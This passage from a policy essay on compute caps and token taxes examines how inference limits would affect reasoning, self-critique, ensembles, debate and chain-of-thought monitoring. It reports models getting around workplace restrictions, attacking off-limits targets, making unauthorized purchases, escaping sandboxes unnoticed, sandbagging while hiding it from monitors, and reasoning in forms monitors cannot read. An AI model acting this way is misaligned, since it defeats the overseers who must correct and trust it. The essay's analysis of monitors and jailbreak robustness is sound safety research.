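Aguirre would apply the rules to open-weight models too and enforce the caps through the chips. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s or more, roughly 1,000 H100 chips by Aguirre's estimate, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. But a server with only eight H100s could process 100 million tokens with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in under three hours, assuming, as Epoch AI does, that it runs at a tenth of its maximum speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes that most chip-based controls were designed for training.

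### Limits set for other reasons

Most current proposals aim to raise money or save electricity, so there is no reason to expect them to take effect at the point where AI becomes dangerous. By Oviedo and colleagues' estimates, a cap of 4 watt-hours per query would stop a typical reasoning model at about 5,000 tokens, which is 1/500 of the smaller budget in AISI's hacking tests. The cap could cut off a model working on a student's hard mathematics problem but fail to stop an agent that split an attack into thousands of queries.

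Taxes would hardly deter an attacker. A 3 percent tax would add about $2.55 to an $85 hacking run, and a charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add $50.

A per-query cap could increase the number of AI agents at work. Ord notes that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once. By reducing the inference used per task, a cap would free chips that a company could use to run more copies. A yearly ration would limit total computing, but not the amount spent on the most dangerous tasks.

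Even a well-chosen cap would become looser over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Aguirre cites research finding that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, after five years a fixed cap would allow performance that takes nearly 100 times as much computing today. Aguirre's plan would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate, but each reduction would also leave less computing for safety checks unless the checks became more efficient at the same pace.

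## Whether extra reasoning, self-critique, ensembles and debate buy safety

A compute cap can reduce safety only if the computing it removes was making answers safer. Long reasoning, self-critique, ensembles and debate can each multiply the computing an answer needs, so a tight cap would affect them far more than a classifier that adds 1 percent. More reasoning clearly helps models resist some kinds of attack. But when a model decides whether to help with a harmful request, reasoning beyond the first few steps seems to change little. The other three methods work well only under conditions that ordinary chatbot traffic often doesn't meet.

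### More time to reason

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models thought before answering. They did not train the models specifically against the attacks.

Longer reasoning brought the clearest gains on tasks with one right answer. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. As the model reasoned longer, the attacks' success rate fell toward zero. Sometimes the rate rose first, because a model that reasons very little can't work out seven times the right answer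 even if it tries to follow the attacker's instruction. Longer reasoning also protected a model that looked up facts on web pages where the attacker had planted instructions.

Results on harmful requests were mixed. When the researchers combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 known jailbreaks, the worst tenth of the answers became safer as the model reasoned more. But when another AI model could rewrite a request up to 25 times and learn from each failure, it usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the target reasoned. The attacker often removed every sign of bad intent, until a helpful answer no longer clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't use that time to close a loophole in it.

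Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

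The lowest level was clearly the weakest. On reused attacks, nearly all the improvement had occurred by level 3. Each average in the first row is based on only 20 successful prompts, so the small differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 are probably noise.

Going from the lowest level to the highest doubled the attacker's work, a modest gain. Anthropic's newest classifier cascade adds about 1 percent more computing, and attackers found one serious weakness in it in about 198,000 attempts. The two tests covered different harms and counted success differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a company with limited computing for dangerous requests would have good reason to prioritize the cascade.

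Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that gets a model to reason less, which makes other attacks more likely to work. The prompt worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A cap on reasoning tokens could have a similar effect on every conversation, with no effort from the attacker.

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI had already tried to make reasoning useful for safety by training models on its written rules. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training, shows it the relevant rules along with each prompt, and collects its reasoning and answers. It then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the rest, so that the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. A second model that can see the rules then scores new answers, and OpenAI uses the scores for further training.

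The resulting model, o1, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests. In one example, a user writes a request in a simple letter-substitution code and asks the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, recognizes that the user wants help hiding from the police, and refuses. That would be hard without reasoning, since the model has to decode the request before it can judge it. But o1 was also trained differently from the other models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the computation it did while answering.

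### Decisions before the visible reasoning

A cleaner test is to turn reasoning on and off in the same model. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) did this with four open-weight models from the Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS families, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones.

They first trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse a request, using the model's internal activity at the first reasoning token. They measured the probe's accuracy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that the model refuses than to a randomly chosen one that it answers. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe reached 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models, while a predictor that saw only the first token's text did little better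 than chance.

So the outcome was mostly settled before the models wrote any visible reasoning. Ri and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a fault, because some requests are so plainly harmful or harmless that they need no reasoning. It also doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect, so they ran three more tests.

In one, they cut off each chain of thought after a fifth of its length and had the model write eight final answers from that point. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

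disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was already below 0.2. A value of 0.2 could mean that about 5 percent of the answers went against the majority every time, or that one chain in five was still a toss-up and the rest had fixed the outcome. Later reasoning reduced the disagreement further but seldom reversed the decision.

Next, they compared 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning on against 32 with it off. For 70 to 97 percent of the prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, the majority outcome stayed the same. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, three models tended to comply more often, including with harmful requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more often, including harmless requests.

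The last test looked at passages where the reasoning seems to change direction, for example from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward compliance. Between 15 and 34 percent of the chains of thought contained such a change. Ri and colleagues generated 100 answers from just before each change and 100 from just after it. The refusal rate didn't shift significantly in 71 to 92 percent of cases. When it did shift, it nearly always moved in the direction the text implied, so these models do sometimes deliberate about safety, but not often.

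### How the findings fit together

These results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies tested harmful requests, and the OpenAI researchers also saw little benefit on those requests once the attacker could adapt. Their best results came on tasks where the rule was clear and the hard part was applying it. Ri and colleagues measured only whether models refused, which often depends on what the model counts as harmful rather than on a calculation it can get right by working longer.

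How much extra reasoning helps also depends on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that size doesn't explain the difference. It proposes that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble something in the model's training. If so, OpenAI's models may have had more to gain from reasoning. The models that Ri and colleagues tested complied with between 26.5 and 86.9 percent of a deliberately difficult set of harmful prompts.

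But small open models can also benefit from longer reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that making models such as DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi reason longer made them more robust. When Ri and colleagues forced their models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally stop, however, refusals didn't improve. The two papers studied overlapping model families, so the kind of attack probably explains more of the difference than model size does.

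Wu and colleagues found the opposite effect when attackers could see the reasoning. Longer reasoning made the models less robust, because harmful content in the chain of thought counted as a failure even if the final answer was safe. Suppose every 1,000 reasoning tokens have a 1 percent chance of revealing something dangerous. Over 10,000 tokens, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 percent.

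Longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85 to 90 percent when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent with five distractions. The effect didn't appear on standard arithmetic tests, so it depends on distracting material in the question. A monitor that reads long conversations full of irrelevant detail might have the same problem.

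Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to safety. Claude Sonnet 4 said it was willing to be turned off 60 percent of the time with little reasoning and 47 percent with a lot. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent, and DeepSeek R1's hardly changed. Most of the other results were flat or noisy. The questions were multiple-choice, and Claude often doubted in its reasoning whether its preference to continue was real, so the answers are weak evidence of what a model would actually do. But they do show that a test with short reasoning can miss how a model answers after long reasoning.

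Companies could settle much of this by publishing safety scores for the same model at several reasoning levels, but they mostly publish scores for one level at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) announces performance curves across reasoning levels but gives each model a single score for resistance to planted instructions. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an update to ChatGPT, explains that the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that setting represents the vast majority of usage. The company tests dangerous capabilities at the highest setting.

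At that low setting, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers to between 77 and 99.7 percent of some deliberately difficult prompts, depending on the subject. It matched the previous default model except on gore and sexual content, where it did worse. Most ChatGPT conversations already use very little reasoning, so a cap on long reasoning would change their safety little.

OpenAI reports many results for its later model, GPT-6 Astra, at the maximum reasoning setting, and they show that a model can reason extensively and still ignore restrictions. In one test, models met a warning or restriction while doing office work. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. In a hacking exercise with planted off-limits targets, Sol attacked them 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did. Since both models used the maximum setting,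 the difference must come mainly from how OpenAI built and trained them.

A few lines of instruction can also reduce harm. In another set of workplace tests, Sol caused unintended harm, such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data, 18.8 percent of the time. When OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask the user for permission, the rate fell to 8.0 percent. Reading the policy uses some tokens, but hardly any compute cap would rule it out.

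A cap on reasoning would therefore probably do little harm to ordinary refusals. It could do more harm to agents that read untrusted web pages and to models facing requests that are in code or otherwise disguised, because extra reasoning has an identifiable benefit in those cases.

### Self-critique

One round of self-critique takes three model calls (draft, critique and revision), and two rounds take five. Compute may rise faster than the number of calls, because each later call also processes the earlier text.

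Self-critique has a poor record when the model gets no outside feedback. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 solve grade-school math problems and then review their answers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round of review and 89.0 percent after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9 percent to 74.7 percent. Accuracy improved only when the researchers used the correct answers to tell the models when to stop revising, which raised GPT-4 to 97.5 percent and GPT-3.5 to 84.3 percent.

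Some simple algebra shows why. Let a be the share of drafts that are right, f the share of wrong drafts that the critique fixes, and b the share of right drafts that it spoils. The new accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

which is higher than a only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab. When a is 95.5 percent, the model has to fix wrong drafts at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Telling the model which drafts are right makes b zero, so any fix is a gain.

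The same condition applies to safety, and is stricter there because most drafts are harmless. If 99 percent of drafts are fine, a critic that spoils 1 percent of the fine ones would have to fix nearly every bad one to break even on the number of bad answers. A company may still want such a critic, since a needless refusal is usually much less serious than instructions for a weapon.

Outside feedback helps models correct themselves. A coding agent can run its program, see a test fail and fix the fault, so it doesn't have to find the fault with the same judgment that produced it. Training also helps. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with a Gemini model that lost 11.2 percentage points on competition mathematics when it revised its answers. After training, it gained 4.4 points from revising. Current reasoning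 models have had much more training of this general kind and do a lot of their correcting within the chain of thought, so the figures for GPT-4 probably understate what they can do. But they can still check too much. Gema and colleagues found that on logic puzzles, models often second-guessed sound deductions in their longest chains of thought and tested far more possibilities than necessary.

Critique can also work when judging a reply is easier than writing one. A model can detect laboratory instructions in a reply without being able to explain how to make a pathogen. Anthropic's low-compute method of having Claude assess its own conversations relies on this.

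Ri and colleagues tested how refusals are affected by a form of self-critique in which the model pauses at intervals to reflect on safety. They compared it with a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. In each cell below, the first number is the share of harmful requests the model complied with, and the second is the share of harmless requests it refused. Lower is better for both.

| Model | No intervention | Periodic self-reflection | Short reminder at the start |
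|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 68.2% / 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 30.7% / 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 31.9% / 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 22.5% / 48.8% |

Self-reflection did not reduce harmful compliance in Qwen and slightly increased it in GPT-OSS. It prevented many harmful answers in Olmo and Phi, but it also made them refuse far more harmless requests. In all four models, the short reminder reduced harmful compliance more than self-reflection did and also caused more needless refusals. Both interventions mostly made the models more cautious about everything, and repeated reflection had no clear advantage over a single reminder, which takes almost no computing.

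*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* provides more encouraging evidence about short reminders. Its system, SafeThink, monitors a model's reasoning and adds a brief reminder to think safely when the reasoning turns harmful. The reminder is needed only in the first few steps, which fits the finding by Ri and colleagues that the outcome is settled early. If most of the benefit comes from a sentence or two near the beginning, a cap that cut off the end of the reasoning would preserve that benefit.

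### Ensembles and shared mistakes

Suppose a checker misses 10 percent of harmful requests. If a service runs n such checkers and blocks a request when any of them flags it, a harmful request gets through only if all n miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.1^n. Two checkers together miss 1 percent of harmful requests, three miss 0.1 percent and five miss 0.001 percent, while the compute required rises only in proportion to n.

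Independence means that knowing one checker missed a request tells you nothing about whether the next one will. That is unlikely for models that learned from similar text, and even less likely for several runs of the same model. To see the effect, suppose that with probability ρ (rho) all the checkers share the same result, and that otherwise they err independently. If each misses a share m of harmful requests, the chance that all of them miss is

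ρm + (1 − ρ)m^n

and ρ is also the correlation between any two checkers' errors. With m at 10 percent:

| Checkers | Independent (ρ = 0) | Slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1) | Strongly correlated (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The miss rate never falls below ρm, however many checkers the service adds. With a correlation of just 0.1, five checkers miss about a thousand times as many requests as they would if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the second checker removes nearly half the misses, and the next three remove very few more.

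The tests on o1-preview indicate how strongly errors are correlated in practice. At the highest reasoning level, testers needed 22.6 attempts per success, a success rate of about 4 percent, but prompts that had already worked at another level succeeded 19 percent of the time. At the lowest level, the figures were about 9 percent and 36 percent. An attack that works at one reasoning level is thus about four times as likely to work at another as a fresh attempt is. In the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of very roughly 0.15 to 0.3. A checker at another reasoning level would help, but much less than if its errors were independent.

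Using models from different companies reduces correlated errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed. An attacker makes the correlation worse by searching for prompts that get past every checker at once.

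False alarms also add up. If each of five independent checkers wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests, and any one of them can block, the service refuses 4.9 percent of harmless requests. Requiring a majority of three such checkers would cut that to 0.03 percent. But if each checker misses 10 percent of harmful requests, the majority vote would miss 2.8 percent of them, compared with 0.1 percent when any one of the three can block. Ri and colleagues used a stricter vote to label answers in their study, counting a refusal only if at least three of four classifiers agreed.

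Designers can get variety with less compute by combining methods that fail differently, as Anthropic does with a probe and a classifier. They can also run one model on several altered copies of an input and take the consensus, which has made image classifiers harder to fool. Zaremba and colleagues note that the alterations have to suit the attacks the designer expects, so this may not help against a new attack.

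Most limits would leave room for an ensemble of small checkers, but not one of full-size models. If a cap allowed twice the computing of an ordinary answer, a service could run two full-size models instead of five. That would raise the miss rate from 0.001 percent to 1 percent if the models' errors were independent, but only from 5.0 to 5.5 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The cap would do the most damage to the ensembles that work best, which may be rare.

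### Debate and its cost

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model take turns arguing for their answers and pointing out each other's mistakes, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win even when the judge couldn't have answered the question alone.

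With R rounds, a debate takes two calls per round and one for the judge, or 2R + 1 in total. The number of tokens grows faster, because each debater has to read everything said so far. If every speech has s tokens and both debaters write at the same time in each round, a debater in round r reads 2(r − 1)s tokens and writes another s. Over the whole debate, each debater processes R²s tokens, and the judge reads 2Rs. The total is

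2R²s + 2Rs = 2R(R + 1)s.

A three-round debate takes seven calls and 24 times as many tokens as a direct answer, or about 16 times as many if the system stores earlier computation to avoid rereading. A five-round debate takes 60 times as many without such storage. If the debaters write 16 drafts of every speech and submit the most persuasive one, a three-round debate needs 96 drafts.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measured how much debate helps a judge choose the right answer. The debaters had read a story and argued about a question with two possible answers. The judge could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time with a debate and 60 percent without one. AI judges' accuracy rose from 48 percent, no better than guessing, to 76 percent.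 Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which supports the idea that honest debaters have an advantage.

Much of this gain came from information that the judge would otherwise have lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat direct answers when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic. Debate consistently beat having a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer. A debate that uses 16 or 24 times the usual compute would make little sense for a request that a classifier can already recognize as dangerous, but it might make sense for a rare decision that no available judge understands, such as whether a complicated change to a company's software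 contains a hidden flaw.

Theorists have tried to reduce the computing that debate requires. In the original proposal, a judge who can check only a short argument could in principle settle very complicated questions, because the debaters need to explore only the single line of argument on which they disagree. But to be sure of winning, the honest debater might need computing that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives protocols in which the honest debater's work grows much more slowly, as a fixed power of the length of the original task, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially more computing.

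As a simplified example of how the judge can do so little, suppose a debater claims to know the result of a million-step calculation. The opponent asks for the intermediate result halfway through and says which half contains an error. They keep halving the disputed part until, after 20 divisions, only one step remains, since 2^20 is just over a million. The judge checks only that step, but each debater still has to know the whole calculation, so the debate takes at least about twice as much compute as doing the task once.

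This requires a task that breaks down into checkable steps. A dishonest debater may also be able to build an argument so tangled that nobody can find the mistake it must contain. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers address this problem by having one debater divide a claim into smaller claims while the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. They prove that honesty can win without impractical amounts of computing, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

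A per-query cap that counted the whole debate would rule out most debates on live requests. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. A cap on customers' queries would not affect that use, but a yearly limit on all inference might.

The table summarizes the four methods. The energy figure for reasoning is the difference between short and long answers in the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues. Most of that reasoning would help with the answer as well as with safety.

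| Method | Cost compared with a plain answer | Measured or calculated gain | Sensitivity to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, harmful requests | Up to about 13 times | Twice as many attempts per successful human attack on o1-preview; no overall gain in four open models | Low after the first few steps |
| Long reasoning, planted instructions | Up to about 13 times | Attack success falls toward zero in many tests | High for agents on long tasks |
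| Self-critique without feedback | 3 calls for one round, 5 for two | GPT-4 lost 4 points in one round; training can turn the loss into a gain | Low, since there is little to lose |
| Self-critique with outside feedback | 3 calls or more, plus the tests | GPT-4 gained 2 points when told which answers were right | High on long tasks |
| Ensemble of n full-size models | n times | With two members, misses fall from 10% to 1% if errors are independent and to 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5 | High, especially if errors are independent |
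| Three-round debate | About 16 to 24 times | Human judges rose from 60% to 88% when they couldn't see the text | Very high on live queries; none if the cap exempts training |

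## Whether pressure on tokens would make reasoning harder to monitor

Reasoning that doesn't improve a model's answer can still help safety, because a monitor can read it. If a model writes "this test is too hard, so I'll fake the result," the monitor can detect the cheating even if the final answer looks normal. A cap or tax on tokens would encourage companies to remove this kind of text. Most of the proposed taxes are probably too small to have much effect, but a hard cap counted in tokens could make reasoning significantly harder to monitor.

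### What a monitor learns from the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, calls readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for safety. It gives two reasons why models reveal what they are doing. First, models sometimes have to. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through the layers, and the model can carry a result back to the earlier layers only by writing it down, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. Second, models often write out their reasoning from habit, even when they don't need to. Pressure on tokens would remove this habitual text first, because the model loses little by leaving it out.

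OpenAI tried to measure how much monitors gain from the text. In a test suite that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025, one model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The suite has three kinds of test, which OpenAI describes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra:

- The researchers plant something in the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the answer.
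- The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps it took.
- The monitor has to predict something the researchers can check, such as whether the model's code cheats on a test.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Monitors generally did better when the model had reasoned for longer, and those that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the model's actions.

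Guan and colleagues also found that a small model that reasons at length can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing overall, and they call this extra computing the "monitorability tax". A government tax could make the extra expense much larger, depending on what the government counts.

### From shorter reasoning to none

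A charge on tokens could change reasoning in three stages. The company would first shorten the reasoning, by lowering the default effort or by penalizing length in training. Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 0.0001 points per token. A 50-token passage is then worth writing only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than half a percentage point. A remark about an instruction the model has decided to ignore may be all a monitor needs, but it doesn't raise that chance, so training removes it.

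Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a length penalty. Another model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer and whether a person could follow it. The table shows the combined score on science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

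| Test | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell steadily, but the largest drop was only about 8 percent. The scores are a model's ratings of the text, so they don't show how much more misbehavior a monitor would have missed.

Anwar and colleagues then reversed part of the damage. They rewarded the model when its output was more likely given its own reasoning than given the reasoning from its other attempts at the same question. This trains the model to include information about its output in its reasoning, without specifying what a monitor checks for. On GPQA-Diamond, the extra training recovered 56.3 percent of the lost score and kept 80.2 percent of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered only 23.6 percent of the lost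 score and kept 72.5 percent of the savings.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the loss is inevitable. It compares three common ways of training models to be brief, two of which resemble limits that governments might set. ThinkPrune cuts off every training answer at a fixed number of tokens, much like a hard cap. A group length penalty rewards an answer for being shorter than the model's other attempts, which is closer to a tax. The third, L1, gives the model a target length and penalizes answers that are longer or shorter.

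In the second stage, the wording becomes compressed or idiosyncratic. Korbak and colleagues warn that models trained only on whether their answers are right can drift away from ordinary English, and a penalty on length would add to the pressure to do so. GPT-6 Astra already shows signs of this. According to OpenAI, AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models. People can generally still understand the reasoning, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning, and there is preliminary evidence that it gets harder to read later in a long task.

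The last stage is reasoning that produces no text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes one method, a "looped" transformer, which feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, perhaps many times, before the model writes anything. Each pass is a step of reasoning, but only the model can decode the numbers passed from one step to the next. OpenAI uses this method in part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers there said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

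Several of the safety experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. A tax on written tokens would give all of them the same reason to go further.

### Counting tokens and counting FLOP

Hidden reasoning still uses computing, so a limit on FLOP or electricity would count it and a limit on tokens would not. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, half of them in a block that can loop. An ordinary token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If the token passes through the block 20 times, it takes

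10^11 + 20 × 10^11 = 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP.

The table compares three ways for a company to get an equally good answer. In the second, the company uses a small model with 20 billion active parameters that reasons for longer, as Guan and colleagues suggest. The FLOP levy is set to raise the same amount from the first option as the token levy does. The numbers are illustrative.

| Way of reasoning | Tokens | FLOP | Levy of 50 cents per million tokens | Levy on FLOP |
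|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, written out | 1,000 | 2.0 × 10^14 | 0.05 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Small model, written out at length | 6,000 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 0.3 cents | 0.06 cents |
| Large model, mostly looped | 100 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 0.005 cents | 0.053 cents |

The small model is the easiest of the three to monitor, and the token levy on it is 60 times the levy on the looped model, which is the hardest to monitor. The levy on FLOP is only 14 percent higher for the small model than for the looped model.

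A levy on FLOP isn't always neutral, though. Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched ordinary ones using 50 to 90 percent less compute. If looping saved 90 percent in this example, the levy on FLOP would fall to 0.005 cents, the same as the levy on tokens. But any other method that saved as much compute would lower the levy equally, including one that left the reasoning in plain text.

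The choice of unit also affects the incentive to use a method called Prefix Sliding. Kahn explains that it keeps the prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of those in between. A limit on FLOP or electricity encourages its use because the model has less text to reread, but a token levy doesn't because the model has already written the discarded tokens. A monitor that reads the reasoning as it appears would still see all of it, but one that reads only what is left at the end could miss most of it.

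Of the taxes proposed so far, Kelly's would probably favor hidden reasoning most, because it appears to count the data a model generates, and looping generates none. Salinas's electricity tax counts both kinds of reasoning, as does a tax on revenue if the company charges the same for the answer either way. None of these taxes would reward readable reasoning, and a meter can't detect whether reasoning is readable. Ansari lists monitorability as a separate way to verify what a model is doing, and it has no equivalent among controls built into chips.

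### Models are already becoming harder to monitor

No law has put pressure on tokens yet, but the most advanced models have become harder to monitor anyway. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. This is mostly because Astra writes less, and it more often writes nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when the researchers compared long chains of thought of similar length. It remained on a few tests because Astra gave a plausible independent reason for an answer that something else had influenced. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says it didn't set out to make Astra write less.

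Astra also needs to write less than Sol to solve mathematics problems. AISI tested how hard a problem each model could solve half the time without writing any steps, and measured difficulty by how long the problem would take a person. Astra could solve problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI notes that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

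When a model could do only a few minutes' worth of work without writing out its reasoning, a penalty on length could remove only a limited amount of text before the answers got worse. If a model can do half an hour's worth, a company that sets a token limit can cut much more text for the same loss of quality. Korbak and colleagues describe a protection in which hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, and that protection would then cover fewer tasks.

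Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI instructed models to reason under constraints, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so a cap would keep reasoning at lengths where a model can most easily leave things out.

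AISI found similar changes at other companies. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one test, models tried to get out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions and couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

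The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI ran the test on a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

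OpenAI's results suggest that reading the actions and the reasoning together works best. In one set of simulated sabotage tasks, a specialized monitor that saw both caught nearly everything. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect, because a model that does badly on purpose acts like one that isn't good enough, and its reasoning may be the only evidence. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the reasoning caught less than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly 100 percent for Sol.

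OpenAI has responded by spending more on monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, an online essay, argues that the company seems to be playing down how much monitorability it has lost. Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had asked developers to publish monitorability results for their models. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file those results with the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

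### What shorter reasoning might not lose

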